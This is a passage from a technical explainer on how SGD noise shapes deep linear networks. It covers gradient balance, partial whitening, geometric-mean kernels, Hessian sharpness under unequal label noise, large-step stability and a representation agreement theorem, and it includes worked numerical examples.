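Φ_(i−1) = k T Φ_(i−1) T,

where T = W_i^T W_i and k = α_(i−1)/α_i.

Take the eigenvectors of T as coordinate axes, and let τ_j be its eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of the layer. The j-th diagonal entry φ_j of Φ_(i−1) is the variance of the activity along axis j, and the equation requires

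φ_j = k τ_j² φ_j.

Either the activity has no variance along this axis, or τ_j = 1/√k. The layer therefore scales every direction along which the activity varies by the same factor. Ziyin and colleagues use the same matrix equation to show that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers match, and then derive the equal singular values from the remaining conditions.

If a middle layer amplified one direction more than another, signals in that direction would be relatively strong after the layer, and the returning noise in that direction would be relatively strong before it. The two covariances could then match on one side of the layer but not on both.

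If the hidden layers have more than d units, a middle layer can also contain weights, omitted from the formula, that map unused directions to unused directions. These weights receive no signal and no backpropagated noise, so they affect neither the loss nor the gradient fluctuation. Even slight weight decay would drive them to zero.

### The outer layers and the scale

For the first layer, write X = W_1 Σx^(1/2) and Y = Σε^(1/2) W_D ... W_2. Their product Y X is V', and gradient balance at the first hidden layer becomes

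X X^T = α_1 Y^T Y.

Up to the factor α_1, this is the condition for balanced layers, applied to a two-layer factorisation of V' instead of V. It has the same kind of solution. Multiplying by X^T on the left and X on the right gives (X^T X)² = α_1 V'^T V', so

X = α_1^(1/4) U_1 S^(1/2) R.

Multiplying X on the right by Σx^(-1/2) gives the formula for W_1. The same argument at the last hidden layer gives W_D. Ziyin and Chuang treat every pair of neighbouring layers this way, holding all other layers fixed, which reduces a deep network to a series of two-layer problems.

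In this solution, X and Y are always aligned, but W_1 and W_D need not be. In a two-layer network, the output directions of W_1 can differ from the input directions of W_2 when the principal axes of Σx or Σε differ from those of the target map. With three or more layers, neighbouring layers are always aligned on the directions in use, because an isometry stretches all of these equally, so any set of perpendicular directions can serve as its singular vectors.

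The traces determine the scale. The total gradient noise in layer i is 4 Tr Φ_(i−1) Tr Ψ_i, and taking the trace of the balance condition shows that it is the same in every layer. At each hidden layer, the solution also gives Tr Φ_i Tr Ψ_i = (Tr S)². It follows that every layer except the last multiplies the total variance of the signal by the same number, c². Following the signal from the input to the last layer then gives

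c^(2D) = (Tr S)² / (Tr Σx · Tr Σε),

which is the constant in the theorem.

Gradient balance is a condition on the slope, so the solution could in principle be something other than a minimum. An inequality rules this out. For any factorisation of V, the product Tr Φ_i Tr Ψ_i is at least (Tr S)², because the sum of the singular values of a matrix product is at most the product of the factors' norms. The mean of the layers' gradient noise is also at least their geometric mean. Together, these two facts give

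gradient fluctuation ≥ 4D (Tr Σx · Tr Σε)^(1/D) (Tr S)^(2−2/D).

The solution attains this bound. In the two-layer running example, Tr Σx = 10, Tr Σε = 2 and Tr S = 7.07, so the bound is 253, which is the value for gradient balance in the previous section's table.

Depth changes little in this solution. Removing the middle layers would leave a two-layer network whose first and last layers have the same form as before, apart from their scale. As D grows, c approaches 1 and the middle layers become pure rotations. In the 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues therefore describe the first and last layers as the only ones that process information.

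### What "whitening" means here

The first layer is W_1 = U_1 Σ_1 R Σx^(-1/2), and its factors act on an input from right to left. Σx^(-1/2) makes the input white. R then rotates it so that each coordinate corresponds to one singular value of V'. Σ_1 multiplies each coordinate by the square root of its singular value, up to a common factor, and U_1 places the result in the hidden layer. The covariance of the hidden activity is

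Φ_1 = c² (Tr Σx / Tr S) U_1 S U_1^T.

The first layer thus whitens the input and then gives it a new covariance, with variances proportional to the singular values in S. The hidden activity is white on the directions in use only if these singular values are all equal.

How white the hidden layer becomes depends on the label noise. Suppose that V is the identity, so the network copies its inputs, and that Σx = diag(4, 1), where diag(a, b) stands for the diagonal matrix with entries a and b. Each singular value is then the standard deviation of an input times the standard deviation of the noise on the corresponding output:

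| Noise variances | Singular values in S | Ratio of hidden variances | Ratio of stretches in the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1.41 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 16 and 1 | 8 and 1 | 8 to 1 | 1.41 to 1 |

The hidden layer is white only in the first row, where the weaker input has the noisier label. In the third row, the first layer doesn't whiten at all, and in the fourth it makes the variances more unequal than in the input.

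The second row, with equal noise, is the simplest case in which the first layer whitens the input halfway. Let v1 and v2 be the hidden variances. Because the later layers must undo whatever the first layer does, the noise returning to the hidden layer has variances 4/v1 and 1/v2. At a given hidden layer, the gradient fluctuation depends on the product of the two totals,

(v1 + v2)(4/v1 + 1/v2).

Copying the input, with v1 = 4 and v2 = 1, gives 5 × 2 = 10. Full whitening, with v1 = v2 = 1, gives 2 × 5 = 10. The selected ratio of 2 to 1 gives 3 × 3 = 9. Full whitening reduces the strong signal but amplifies the returning noise by the same factor, so in this example it is no better than copying the input.

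Ziyin and Chuang describe the first layer as "in effect whitening the data" and add that the hidden representation doesn't depend on the covariance of the input. This is true in the sense that if an invertible matrix re-encodes the inputs while the labels stay the same, the target map changes along with the input covariance, and S does not change. But if the input variances change while V stays fixed, S changes too. For example, raising the larger input variance in the second row from 4 to 9 would change the ratio of the hidden variances from 2:1 to 3:1.

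The last layer transforms the returning noise as the first layer transforms the input. The covariance of W_D^T ε is proportional to U_(D−1) S U_(D−1)^T, so the last layer removes Σε from the noise and gives it the same unequal variances as the signal. When V is the identity, the last layer's weights are smaller for noisier outputs, which reduces the noise reaching the earlier layers. The first layer must then amplify the corresponding inputs to compensate.

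### The kernel is a geometric mean

The representation kernel leaves out the arbitrary rotations U_i. Write it as h_i(x1)^T h_i(x2) = x1^T Γ_i x2, with Γ_i = (W_i ... W_1)^T (W_i ... W_1). Multiplying the balance condition Φ_i = α_i Ψ_i by (W_i ... W_1)^T on the left and by W_i ... W_1 on the right gives

Γ_i Σx Γ_i = α_i V^T Σε V,

because the forward and backward stretches of the network now join up to form V.

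If all these quantities were numbers, Γ_i would be proportional to the square root of (1/Σx) · V²Σε, the geometric mean of 1/Σx and V²Σε. For matrices, the equation has exactly one positive semidefinite solution:

Γ_i = √α_i · Σx^(-1/2) (Σx^(1/2) V^T Σε V Σx^(1/2))^(1/2) Σx^(-1/2).

Apart from the factor √α_i, the right-hand side is the standard definition of the matrix geometric mean of Σx^(-1) and V^T Σε V.

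Σx^(-1) is the kernel of a fully whitened input, and V^T Σε V is the kernel of the noise-free outputs, each weighted by the standard deviation of its noise. The kernel of the hidden representation is a geometric mean of these two, and it is the same in every hidden layer up to the factor √α_i, which equals c^(2i) Tr Σx / Tr S.

Weight decay gives the kernel (V^T V)^(i/D) instead. For two layers, this is the geometric mean of the identity and V^T V. SGD also gives a geometric mean, but with Σx^(-1) in place of the identity and V^T Σε V in place of V^T V. With more layers, the kernel under weight decay moves gradually from the input to the output, whereas under gradient balance it reaches the midpoint in the first layer and stays there.

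The variances in a three-layer network for the running example, with V = [1 1; 2 −2] and Σx = [5 4; 4 5], show this:

| | Gradient balance, sum | Gradient balance, difference | Weight decay, sum | Weight decay, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 11.3 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 14.3 | 4 |
| Output | 18 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Under weight decay, the ratio between the two variances falls by the same factor at each layer, from 9 at the input to 2.25 at the output. Under gradient balance, the ratio is 1.5 (the square root of 2.25) in both hidden layers, which makes them whiter than the input or the output. In general, when all outputs have equal noise, the hidden variances are proportional to the standard deviations of the noise-free output along its principal axes.

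In this example, Σx, V^T V and V^T Σε V have the same eigenvectors, so the geometric mean acts separately on the sum and the difference. When the eigenvectors differ, the formula predicts less obvious features. Take the same correlated inputs and equal noise, but let V = [1 0; 0 2], which treats the two inputs separately. The kernel under weight decay is then diagonal. The geometric mean is

[0.71 −0.44; −0.44 1.21],

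whose negative off-diagonal entries reduce the overlap between two inputs that share what the components have in common. The hidden layer removes part of the correlation between the inputs although the target map doesn't mix them.

The full formula is needed only when the eigenvectors differ, which is also when Arditi and colleagues found that two-layer networks deviated from the prediction.

### A four-layer example

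Let D = 4, V = I, Σε = I and Σx = diag(4, 1), where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Then V' = Σx^(1/2) = diag(2, 1), so S has the entries 2 and 1, and L and R are identity matrices. The traces are

Tr S = 3, Tr Σx = 5, Tr Σε = 2.

The common factor is c = (9/10)^(1/8) = 0.987, and c² = 0.974. For the first layer,

Σ_1² = c² · (5/3) · diag(2, 1) = diag(3.25, 1.62).

Taking square roots and dividing by the standard deviations of the inputs, 2 and 1, gives W_1 = diag(0.90, 1.27). For the last layer,

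Σ_4² = c² · (2/3) · diag(2, 1) = diag(1.30, 0.65),

so W_4 = diag(1.14, 0.81). The two middle layers are 0.987 times the identity. These are the layers without any rotation; inserting a rotation after a layer and its inverse before the next gives all the other solutions.

| | Weights | Variance of the first component | Variance of the second component | Gradient noise in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
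| Input | | 4 | 1 | |
| Layer 1 | diag(0.90, 1.27) | 3.25 | 1.62 | 37.0 |
| Layer 2 | 0.987 I | 3.16 | 1.58 | 37.0 |
| Layer 3 | 0.987 I | 3.08 | 1.54 | 37.0 |
| Layer 4 | diag(1.14, 0.81) | 4 | 1 | 37.0 |

The first layer reduces the ratio of the variances from 4:1 to 2:1. The middle layers keep this ratio, and the last layer restores the original one. For each component, the stretches of the four layers multiply to 1, as they must for the network to copy its input.

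Vanishing weight decay would instead make every layer the identity, up to rotations, because all singular values of V are 1. The variances would stay at 4 and 1 throughout. The gradient noise would be 40 per layer and 160 in total, compared with a total of 147.8 for the selected solution. The total squared norm of the weights would be 8 instead of 8.28.

Partial whitening lowers the gradient fluctuation by only 8% in this example, so the preference for it is weak. The preference becomes stronger when the input variances are more unequal. With variances of 10,000 and 1, the reduction is 40%.

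### The 2024 version of the theorem

In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin and colleagues had already published a many-layer solution in 2024. It has the same structure as the later one but different constants:

c = (Tr S / d)^(1/D),

Σ_1 = Σ_D = (d / Tr S)^((D−2)/(2D)) S^(1/2).

These are the constants of the 2025 theorem with both Tr Σx and Tr Σε replaced by the rank d. They differ because the 2024 proof uses d in place of the total input variance and the total noise variance when it applies the balance condition to the first and last layers.

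For the four-layer example, the 2024 constants give a first layer of diag(0.64, 0.90), middle layers that each equal 1.107 times a rotation, and a last layer of diag(1.28, 0.90). The product is still the identity. However, the gradient noise is 73.5 in the first layer and 29.4 in each of the others, so the layers are not in gradient balance. The total noise is 161.7, slightly higher than for four identity layers.

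The 2024 theorem is also inconsistent with the two-layer condition in the same paper, which does include the traces. The two versions are the same only if Tr Σx = Tr Σε = d, for example when the target map has full rank and all inputs and all label noises have variance 1. The error changes the scale of every layer, but not the isometries in the middle, the form of the outer layers or the shape of the kernel.

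### Tests with more than two layers

Arditi and colleagues also ran their copying task on three-layer networks, with white inputs and unequal label noise. When the noise variances λ_i average 1, the formula predicts singular values of λ_i^(1/4)/√c for the first layer, c for the middle layer and λ_i^(-1/4)/√c for the last, where c is the cube root of the average noise standard deviation.

After 1.5 million steps with a step size of 0.02 and batches of 64, the averages over six runs supported all three predictions. The first layer's singular values rose with the noise, the middle layer's were flat and the last layer's fell. This is the most direct evidence that SGD makes the middle layer a scaled isometry, because it concerns individual singular values and not just norms.

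The experiment tests the response to label noise but cannot show whether the first layer removes the input covariance, because the inputs were already white. The hidden activity was less white than the input because the first layer stretched the signals with noisier labels more than the others.

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin and colleagues checked a weaker consequence of the full balance condition. They trained four-layer linear networks with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to reproduce a teacher network's outputs, without weight decay. The differences in total gradient noise approached zero during training, both between layers and between the incoming and outgoing weights of each hidden unit. These totals must match if the full balance condition holds, but they could also match in layers with unequal singular values.

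In the 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues trained a multilayer linear network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, again without weight decay, and recorded the norm of each layer. The layers all started with the same norm in one run and with randomly different norms in another. Both times, the middle layers converged to a common norm, while the first and last layers ended up with different ones.

The run in which the layers started with unequal norms is more informative. Gradient flow would have preserved the differences between their squared norms, so something else must have removed them, plausibly the noise of SGD. The common norm also fits the formula, in which every middle layer has squared norm c²d. The first and last layers differ because their norms also depend on the covariances of the inputs and the noise.

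But many matrices have the same norm without being scaled isometries, and the experiment did not examine the layers' singular values. MNIST also violates the theorem's assumptions. The correct digit is not a linear function of the pixels, so a linear network's prediction errors depend on the image. Some pixels at the edge are blank in every image, which makes Σx singular. The formula can still apply to the pixels that vary if we replace the inverse with a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions without variance. But the weights from the blank pixels receive no gradient, so they keep their initial values and add to the first layer's norm without affecting the output.

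## Flat minima and when SGD's solution is one of them

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) hypothesised that neural networks generalise better at flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, than at sharp ones. Many researchers believe that the noise of SGD moves training towards flat minima. In deep linear networks, however, SGD with small steps minimises the gradient fluctuation rather than sharpness. The resulting minimum is the flattest one if the label noise is equal in all output directions, and usually a sharper one if it is not.

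This section uses half the squared loss, as Xu and colleagues do, so all curvatures are half what they would be with the full squared loss. The trace of the Hessian, T, is then w1² + w2² for the scalar network.

### One map at any sharpness

At a global minimum of a two-layer network with d_y outputs,

T = Tr Σx · ||W_2||² + d_y · tr(W_1 Σx W_1^T).

The first term is the curvature in the first layer's weights, which is large if the last layer amplifies errors in those weights. The second term is the curvature in the last layer's weights, where the effect of an error is proportional to the variance of the hidden activity.

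Replacing W_2 with c W_2 and W_1 with W_1/c, a case of the rescaling symmetry, multiplies the first term by c² and divides the second by c². For the running example, V = [1 1; 2 −2] with Σx = [5 4; 4 5], the factorisation W_1 = I, W_2 = V gives

T = 100c² + 20/c².

This is 120 for c = 1 and about 10,000 for c = 10, and it has no upper limit. Its smallest value over c is 89, at c of about 0.67. Factorisations that rescale the two signal directions by different amounts can lower it further, to 63.

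Dinh and colleagues (2017) showed that rescaling can make the minima of ReLU networks arbitrarily sharp without changing the networks' predictions. In a deep linear network with invertible Σx, all global minima compute the same map, so they generalise equally well. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) point out in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* that sharpness then only distinguishes between implementations of that map.

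### The least possible trace

With D layers, layer k contributes

||W_D ... W_(k+1)||² · Tr Φ_(k−1)

to T, where Φ_(k−1) is the covariance of the activity that enters the layer. For the last layer, the first factor is d_y. The layer's gradient noise has almost the same form, but it weights each output by its noise variance. If we replace the noise covariance Σε with the identity, the gradient fluctuation becomes proportional to T.

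The lower bound on the gradient fluctuation from the previous section therefore also gives the least possible trace:

T_min = D (Tr Ŝ)^(2(D−1)/D) (d_y Tr Σx)^(1/D),

where Ŝ contains the singular values of V Σx^(1/2). Xu and colleagues prove this formula and give the layers that attain it. They are the layers of SGD's solution with Σε = I. The trace-flattest minimum thus also has scaled isometries in the middle, and its first layer whitens the input halfway.

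T_min depends on the singular values only through their sum, the nuclear norm. Weight decay instead penalises the sum of s^(2/D), which favours low rank more strongly as depth grows. With white inputs, a map with singular values 1.9 and 1.9 permits a flatter minimum than one with 4 and 0 at any depth of two or more layers, because its sum is smaller. Weight decay also favours the map with 1.9 and 1.9 at two layers, but at three or more it favours the map with 4 and 0, which has rank one.

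### Flatness as a choice between maps

The nuclear norm matters when the data do not determine the map. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. Each training example gives a weighted sum of the entries of an unknown matrix, and there are fewer examples than entries, so many matrices fit the data exactly.

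Their main assumption is the restricted isometry property. For every matrix of rank one, the average squared measurement must equal the matrix's squared norm up to a relative error δ. The least trace for a matrix M is then

D (d_x d_y)^(1/D) ||M||_*^(2(D−1)/D)

up to the same relative error, where ||M||_* is the nuclear norm and d_x the number of inputs. The bound agrees with the formula of Xu and colleagues for white inputs. It follows that the flattest solution has nearly the smallest nuclear norm among the matrices that fit the data.

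Choosing the flattest solution helps recover low-rank matrices. With random Gaussian measurements, the flattest solution recovers an unknown matrix of rank r from a number of measurements roughly proportional to r(d_x + d_y). The solution with the smallest sum of squared entries requires a number proportional to d_x d_y.

The assumption is essential. Gatmiry and colleagues also solve the case of a single measurement, which violates it. If the measurement is the sum of the diagonal entries and M is symmetric with nonnegative eigenvalues s, the least trace is proportional to the sum of s^(2−2/D). In very deep networks this is close to the sum of squares, which is 16 for eigenvalues 4 and 0 but 8 for 2 and 2, so the matrix of higher rank is flatter.

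Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers to recover a 60 × 60 matrix of rank 3 from 600 measurements. When they added fresh noise to the labels at every step, SGD reduced the trace and the nuclear norm together. The nuclear norm approached its smallest possible value, and the test error fell drastically. Without label noise, SGD ended with a much larger test error, as one would expect if the drift along the minima needs label noise. However, the runs without label noise sometimes had sudden spikes in the loss, after which the trace, the nuclear norm and the test error were lower. Gatmiry and colleagues have no complete explanation for the spikes.

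Every label in these experiments is a single number, so the noise cannot differ between outputs, and less gradient fluctuation therefore always means less sharpness. With several outputs, a solution can have less gradient fluctuation without being less sharp.

### Unequal label noise makes SGD's solution sharper

Inserting SGD's solution into the formula for T gives the result of Xu and colleagues:

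T_SGD = (D − 1) (Tr S)^((D−2)/D) (Tr Σε · Tr Σx)^(1/D) tr(Σε^(-1) L S L^T) + d_y (Tr S)^(2(D−1)/D) (Tr Σx)^(1/D) / (Tr Σε)^((D−1)/D),

where L and S come from V' = Σε^(1/2) V Σx^(1/2) = L S R. The first D − 1 layers contribute equally to the first term, and the last layer contributes the second. The other eigenvalues of the Hessian are also the same at all of SGD's solutions, because these differ only by rotations of the hidden layers. Multiplying all noise variances by the same number changes nothing, so only the imbalance between them matters.

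If all outputs have equal noise, T_SGD equals T_min. The converse holds when V Σx^(1/2) has full row rank, which means that every output direction contains some predictable signal. Without this condition, unequal noise can also lead to the flattest minimum. For example, this happens if V uses only the first of three outputs and the noise variances are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, because the first output's noise variance equals the average.

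For a worked example, take two inputs and two outputs with V = Σx = I and Σε = diag(1, σ²). Then S = diag(1, σ), and the general formula simplifies to

T_SGD = 2^(1/D) (1 + σ)^(2−2/D) (1 + σ²)^(1/D) [(D − 1)/σ + 2/(1 + σ²)].

The least possible trace is T_min = D · 2^(2(D−1)/D) · 4^(1/D) = 4D, and T_SGD equals it at σ = 1. For this special case in d dimensions, Xu and colleagues print a minimum of D d^((D+2)/D), which disagrees with their own general formula. The correct value is D d². The table shows how many times sharper than the flattest minimum SGD's solution is:

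| Noise variances | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 1 and 16 | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| 1 and 100 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 and 10,000 | 18 | 21 | 25 |

Moderate differences in noise hardly matter. In very deep networks, the ratio approaches (1 + σ)²/(4σ), or about σ/4 for large σ.

The extra curvature comes from the last layer's large weight for the output with less label noise. With two layers and noise variances of 1 and 100, SGD's solution is W_1 = diag(0.38, 1.19) and W_2 = diag(2.67, 0.84), up to a rotation of the hidden layer. The last layer strongly amplifies the signal for the first output, which makes this output sensitive to errors in the first layer's weights, so the loss is sharp in those weights. But the amplification adds little to the gradient fluctuation, because the labels for this output contain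 little noise. The last layer's weight is smaller for the second output, whose labels are noisier.

For general data, Xu and colleagues prove that if V Σx^(1/2) has full rank, T_SGD lies between a constant multiple of D√κ and a constant multiple of Dκ, where κ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. In the example above, κ = σ² when σ > 1, and the sharpness grows like √κ, the same rate as the lower bound. If V V^T commutes with Σε and V^T V with Σx, the same bounds hold for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

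### Experiments with unequal noise

Xu and colleagues tested the formula on three-layer linear networks trained to copy two white inputs. When the noise on both outputs had a standard deviation of 10, SGD converged to the minimum trace of 12. With standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, for which the formula gives a trace of 258, the loss became sharper during training. In further runs, networks that started with very different sharpness ended with the same sharpness.

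They also tracked each layer's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. Under unequal noise, the theory predicts a condition number of 10 for the first and last layers and 1 for the middle layer. The outer layers' condition numbers did rise, while the middle layer's stayed stable. Under equal noise, all three were small.

The sharpening under unequal noise stops when training switches to full-batch descent. It therefore differs from the progressive sharpening that other researchers have seen without minibatch noise, which is caused by the shape of the loss.

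Whether training seems to favor flat or sharp minima also depends on the initialization. With equal layer widths and weights of variance 1/width, the expected initial sharpness is D d_y Tr Σx, regardless of the labels. In the three-layer copying task with equal noise, this is 12, the same as the sharpness after training. If the network has to multiply its inputs by 3 instead, training raises the sharpness from 12 to 52, and if it has to divide them by 3, training lowers it to 2.8.

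The nonlinear experiments used small models:

- a two-layer ReLU network with 4 hidden units, which learned from a teacher network with 100
- a two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units, trained on MNIST with noisy labels and cross-entropy
- a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a sequence one step at a time, with a teacher and student of 100 and 4 hidden units
- a transformer with one attention layer, trained on random sequences of four vectors.

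In all of them, the minima became sharper as the label noise became more unequal, in both regression and classification.

These results support the theory qualitatively, but Xu and colleagues made the noise unequal by reducing it on some outputs, which also reduced the total noise. The total noise does not affect the sharpness in a linear network, but it might in a nonlinear one. The small students also cannot reproduce their teachers exactly, so label noise is not the only source of their errors.

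Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise could explain why transformers become sharper when they learn to predict text. Words such as "the" are often easy to predict, whereas nouns and verbs are much less certain. Their transformer experiment used synthetic data, so it doesn't test this explanation.

### Flatness measured by the largest eigenvalue

The trace of the Hessian adds up the curvature in all directions, while the largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most curved direction. Minimizing the largest eigenvalue gives a different set of flattest minima. With D scalar weights whose product is s, the only non-zero eigenvalue is the sum of (s/w_i)², which is smallest when all the weights have equal size and then equals D s^(2−2/D).

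Mulayoff and Michaeli prove the same result for matrices when the inputs are white. The smallest possible largest eigenvalue is

D s_1^(2−2/D),

where s_1 is the largest singular value of V. The weaker singular values don't appear in it. At every minimum that attains this value, the strongest signal has a path of its own through the network. Each layer stretches this signal by exactly s_1^(1/D), and the direction in which it leaves one layer is a singular direction of the next. Other signals have more freedom, but up to layer k none can grow by more than √D · s_1^(k/D).

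A minimum is flattest in this sense if the largest singular value of every layer is s_1^(1/D). All balanced minima satisfy this condition. With white inputs, the solutions that vanishing weight decay selects and those that gradient flow reaches from a balanced start are therefore among the flattest by largest eigenvalue. Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that the gradient flow case includes square networks whose layers all start as the identity, which is equivalent to starting a linear residual network at zero.

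The trace and the largest eigenvalue can disagree about which minimum is flattest. For three layers, white inputs and V = diag(4, 1), two minima compare as follows:

| | Stretch of the stronger signal in each layer | Stretch of the weaker signal in each layer | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.59, 1.59, 1.59 | 1, 1, 1 | 41.8 | 19.0 |
| Flattest by trace | 1.72, 1.36, 1.72 | 0.86, 1.36, 0.86 | 40.7 | 19.5 |

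The minimum with the smallest Hessian trace is unique up to rotations, and its largest Hessian eigenvalue is not the smallest possible. So no minimum of this network is flattest by both measures, though the numerical difference is small.

It can be larger because the largest eigenvalue constrains the weaker signals so little. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) derives the largest eigenvalue at every global minimum, which Mulayoff and Michaeli had thought intractable. With two layers, this eigenvalue is the sum of the layers' squared largest singular values, and a minimum is flattest exactly when each layer's largest singular value equals √s_1.

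Balanced minima are flat by this measure, but so are some unbalanced ones. For V = diag(11, 2, 1), the layers diag(√11, 3, 1) and diag(√11, 2/3, 1) form a flattest minimum but are not balanced. Their trace is 100, while the smallest possible is 84. This contradicts the claim in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) that flat minima are the balanced ones.

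Weight decay removes this ambiguity. Kamber and Parhi (2026) show that for scalar layers and all but exceptional targets, all minima of the penalised loss have the same Hessian eigenvalues. The same is true for matrix layers when the best end-to-end map is unique, because its balanced factorisations differ only by rotations of the hidden layers.

People often compare the sharpness of two minima by plotting the loss along the straight line between them, but this can mislead. In the two-layer scalar network, (1, 1) is much flatter than (2, 0.5), but the loss along the line between them has the same curvature at both ends. Mulayoff and Michaeli also compared 16 pairs of minima of nonlinear networks, and in each pair the flatter minimum looked sharper along the connecting line.

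### Large steps rule out sharp minima

The largest eigenvalue determines where gradient descent can settle. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the deviation along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. When λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and increases the deviation.

Kamber and Parhi tested this on a three-layer factorisation of a random 10 × 20 matrix. They started gradient descent within 10^(−12) of a minimum, displaced along the steepest direction. When the largest eigenvalue was below 2/η, the weights converged. When it was above 2/η, the weights moved away and the loss rose sharply. Training then settled at another minimum, unless the step was very large.

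If even the flattest minimum is sharper than the limit allows, no minimum is stable. With white inputs, η can therefore be at most 2/(D s_1^(2−2/D)), so deeper networks need smaller steps. Mulayoff and Michaeli found that in ReLU networks that removed noise from images of handwritten digits, the largest step size at which training converged was also roughly proportional to 1/D.

Cohen and colleagues (2021) observed that full-batch training of neural networks often has two phases. The largest eigenvalue first rises, then hovers near 2/η while the loss keeps falling, but unevenly. They called the second phase the edge of stability. According to *Flatland* (2026), training usually diverges at still larger step sizes.

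At the edge of stability, large steps can make the layers more balanced without any noise. Ginsburg (2020), in *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, derives the effect for scalar layers. With two of them, every step multiplies w1² − w2² by

1 − η²(w1w2 − 1)².

With small steps, the error vanishes before the imbalance shrinks much. When the step size is above the stability limit, the error persists, alternating in sign, and the imbalance keeps shrinking.

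For example, suppose gradient descent with η = 0.6 starts at (2, 0.505), next to the minimum (2, 0.5), where the curvature is 4.25, above the limit of 3.33. The oscillations grow for about a dozen steps and then subside, and gradient descent ends near (1.42, 0.70), where the curvature is 2.5. It stops short of the balanced minimum (1, 1) because the oscillations die out once the curvature is below the limit.

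*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) extends this idea to networks with several parallel pathways whose outputs are summed. Under gradient flow, a small initial advantage grows until one pathway carries nearly the whole signal. But with more than two layers, the minimum is flatter when the pathways share the signal. If H pathways of depth D, each with balanced layers, share a signal equally, the largest eigenvalue is H^(2/D−1) times that of a single pathway. For two pathways of 20 layers and a signal of strength 1, sharing lowers the largest eigenvalue from 20 to 10.7.

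In simulations of this network, one pathway dominated at first, as under gradient flow. With a step size η above 2/20 = 0.1, this minimum was unstable, and the oscillations moved part of the signal to the other pathway until the curvature had fallen to about 2/η. Small nonlinear networks behaved similarly, although they typically needed somewhat larger steps to balance the pathways fully. The theory assumes that the layers within each pathway start balanced, with singular directions that match those of the target.

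Large steps can therefore favor flatter minima while unequal label noise favors sharper ones. In the linear experiment of Xu and colleagues with noise standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the predicted minimum has a largest eigenvalue of about 190, just below the stability limit of 200 for their step size of 0.01. With a slightly larger step or more unequal noise, the predicted minimum would have been unstable. Xu and colleagues derive their formula for small steps and leave open what SGD does when the minimum with the least gradient fluctuation is too sharp for its step size.

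## Why different layers and different networks can learn the same representation

In the solution that SGD selects, all hidden layers of a deep linear network have the same representation kernel up to a factor. Two separately trained networks can also share this kernel, even if they differ in depth and receive the inputs in different forms. Ziyin and colleagues regard this as an idealised version of the much weaker similarity that researchers have measured between large practical models.

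### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that separately trained networks come to represent data in similar ways as they become more capable, even if their architectures, training tasks and types of input differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. Images and texts correspond to the shadows on the wall, and the hypothesis is that the networks converge to a statistical model of the world that produces them.

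Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models' representations of Wikipedia pictures with language models' representations of the pictures' captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models.

Hidden units in two networks have no common order and often differ in number, so such comparisons use kernels. Two scores are common:

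- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the mean activity, treats each kernel as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 only if the centred kernels are the same up to a factor.
- The mutual nearest-neighbour score takes the k examples closest to a given example in each representation, often with k = 10, and averages the fraction that the two lists have in common. It ignores the distances themselves.

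For linear networks the first score has a simple form. If the hidden variances along the same set of input directions are a_1, a_2, ... in one network and b_1, b_2, ... in the other, it is

Σ a_j b_j / √(Σ a_j² · Σ b_j²),

provided that these directions are eigenvectors of both kernels and of Σx. In the two-layer running example, the inputs have variances of 9 and 1 along the sum and difference directions, while the hidden layer under gradient balance has variances in the ratio 3 to 2. The score between the two is 0.89, so a fairly high value doesn't imply that two representations are nearly the same.

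Huh and colleagues conjecture that representations converge for three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks are biased toward simple solutions. They list weight decay as one possible source of this bias.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world of discrete events, in which images and texts each identify every event without loss. Contrastive learners are trained to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. In this world, some of them converge to a kernel whose entries are the pointwise mutual information of two events, which is the logarithm of how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. These frequencies are the same for images and texts, so the learned kernels are also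 the same.

### The agreement theorem

Ziyin and colleagues place a trainable deep linear network between two fixed matrices. Its output is

M1 W_D ... W_1 M2 (M3 x).

M2 stands for the layers before the trained ones, M1 for the layers after them, and M3 for the form in which this network receives the data. All three are invertible and stay fixed during training. A second network can have a different depth, different widths and three different matrices, but it learns the same labels, y = V x + ε.

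The assumptions are otherwise those of the formula for SGD's solution: errors independent of the input, sufficiently wide layers, no weight decay and vanishingly small steps. At any global minimum of the modified loss F, every hidden layer of network A then agrees with every hidden layer of network B:

h_A(x) = c_0 R h_B(x),

where c_0 is a number and R rotates the directions in use. The kernels are therefore equal up to the factor c_0².

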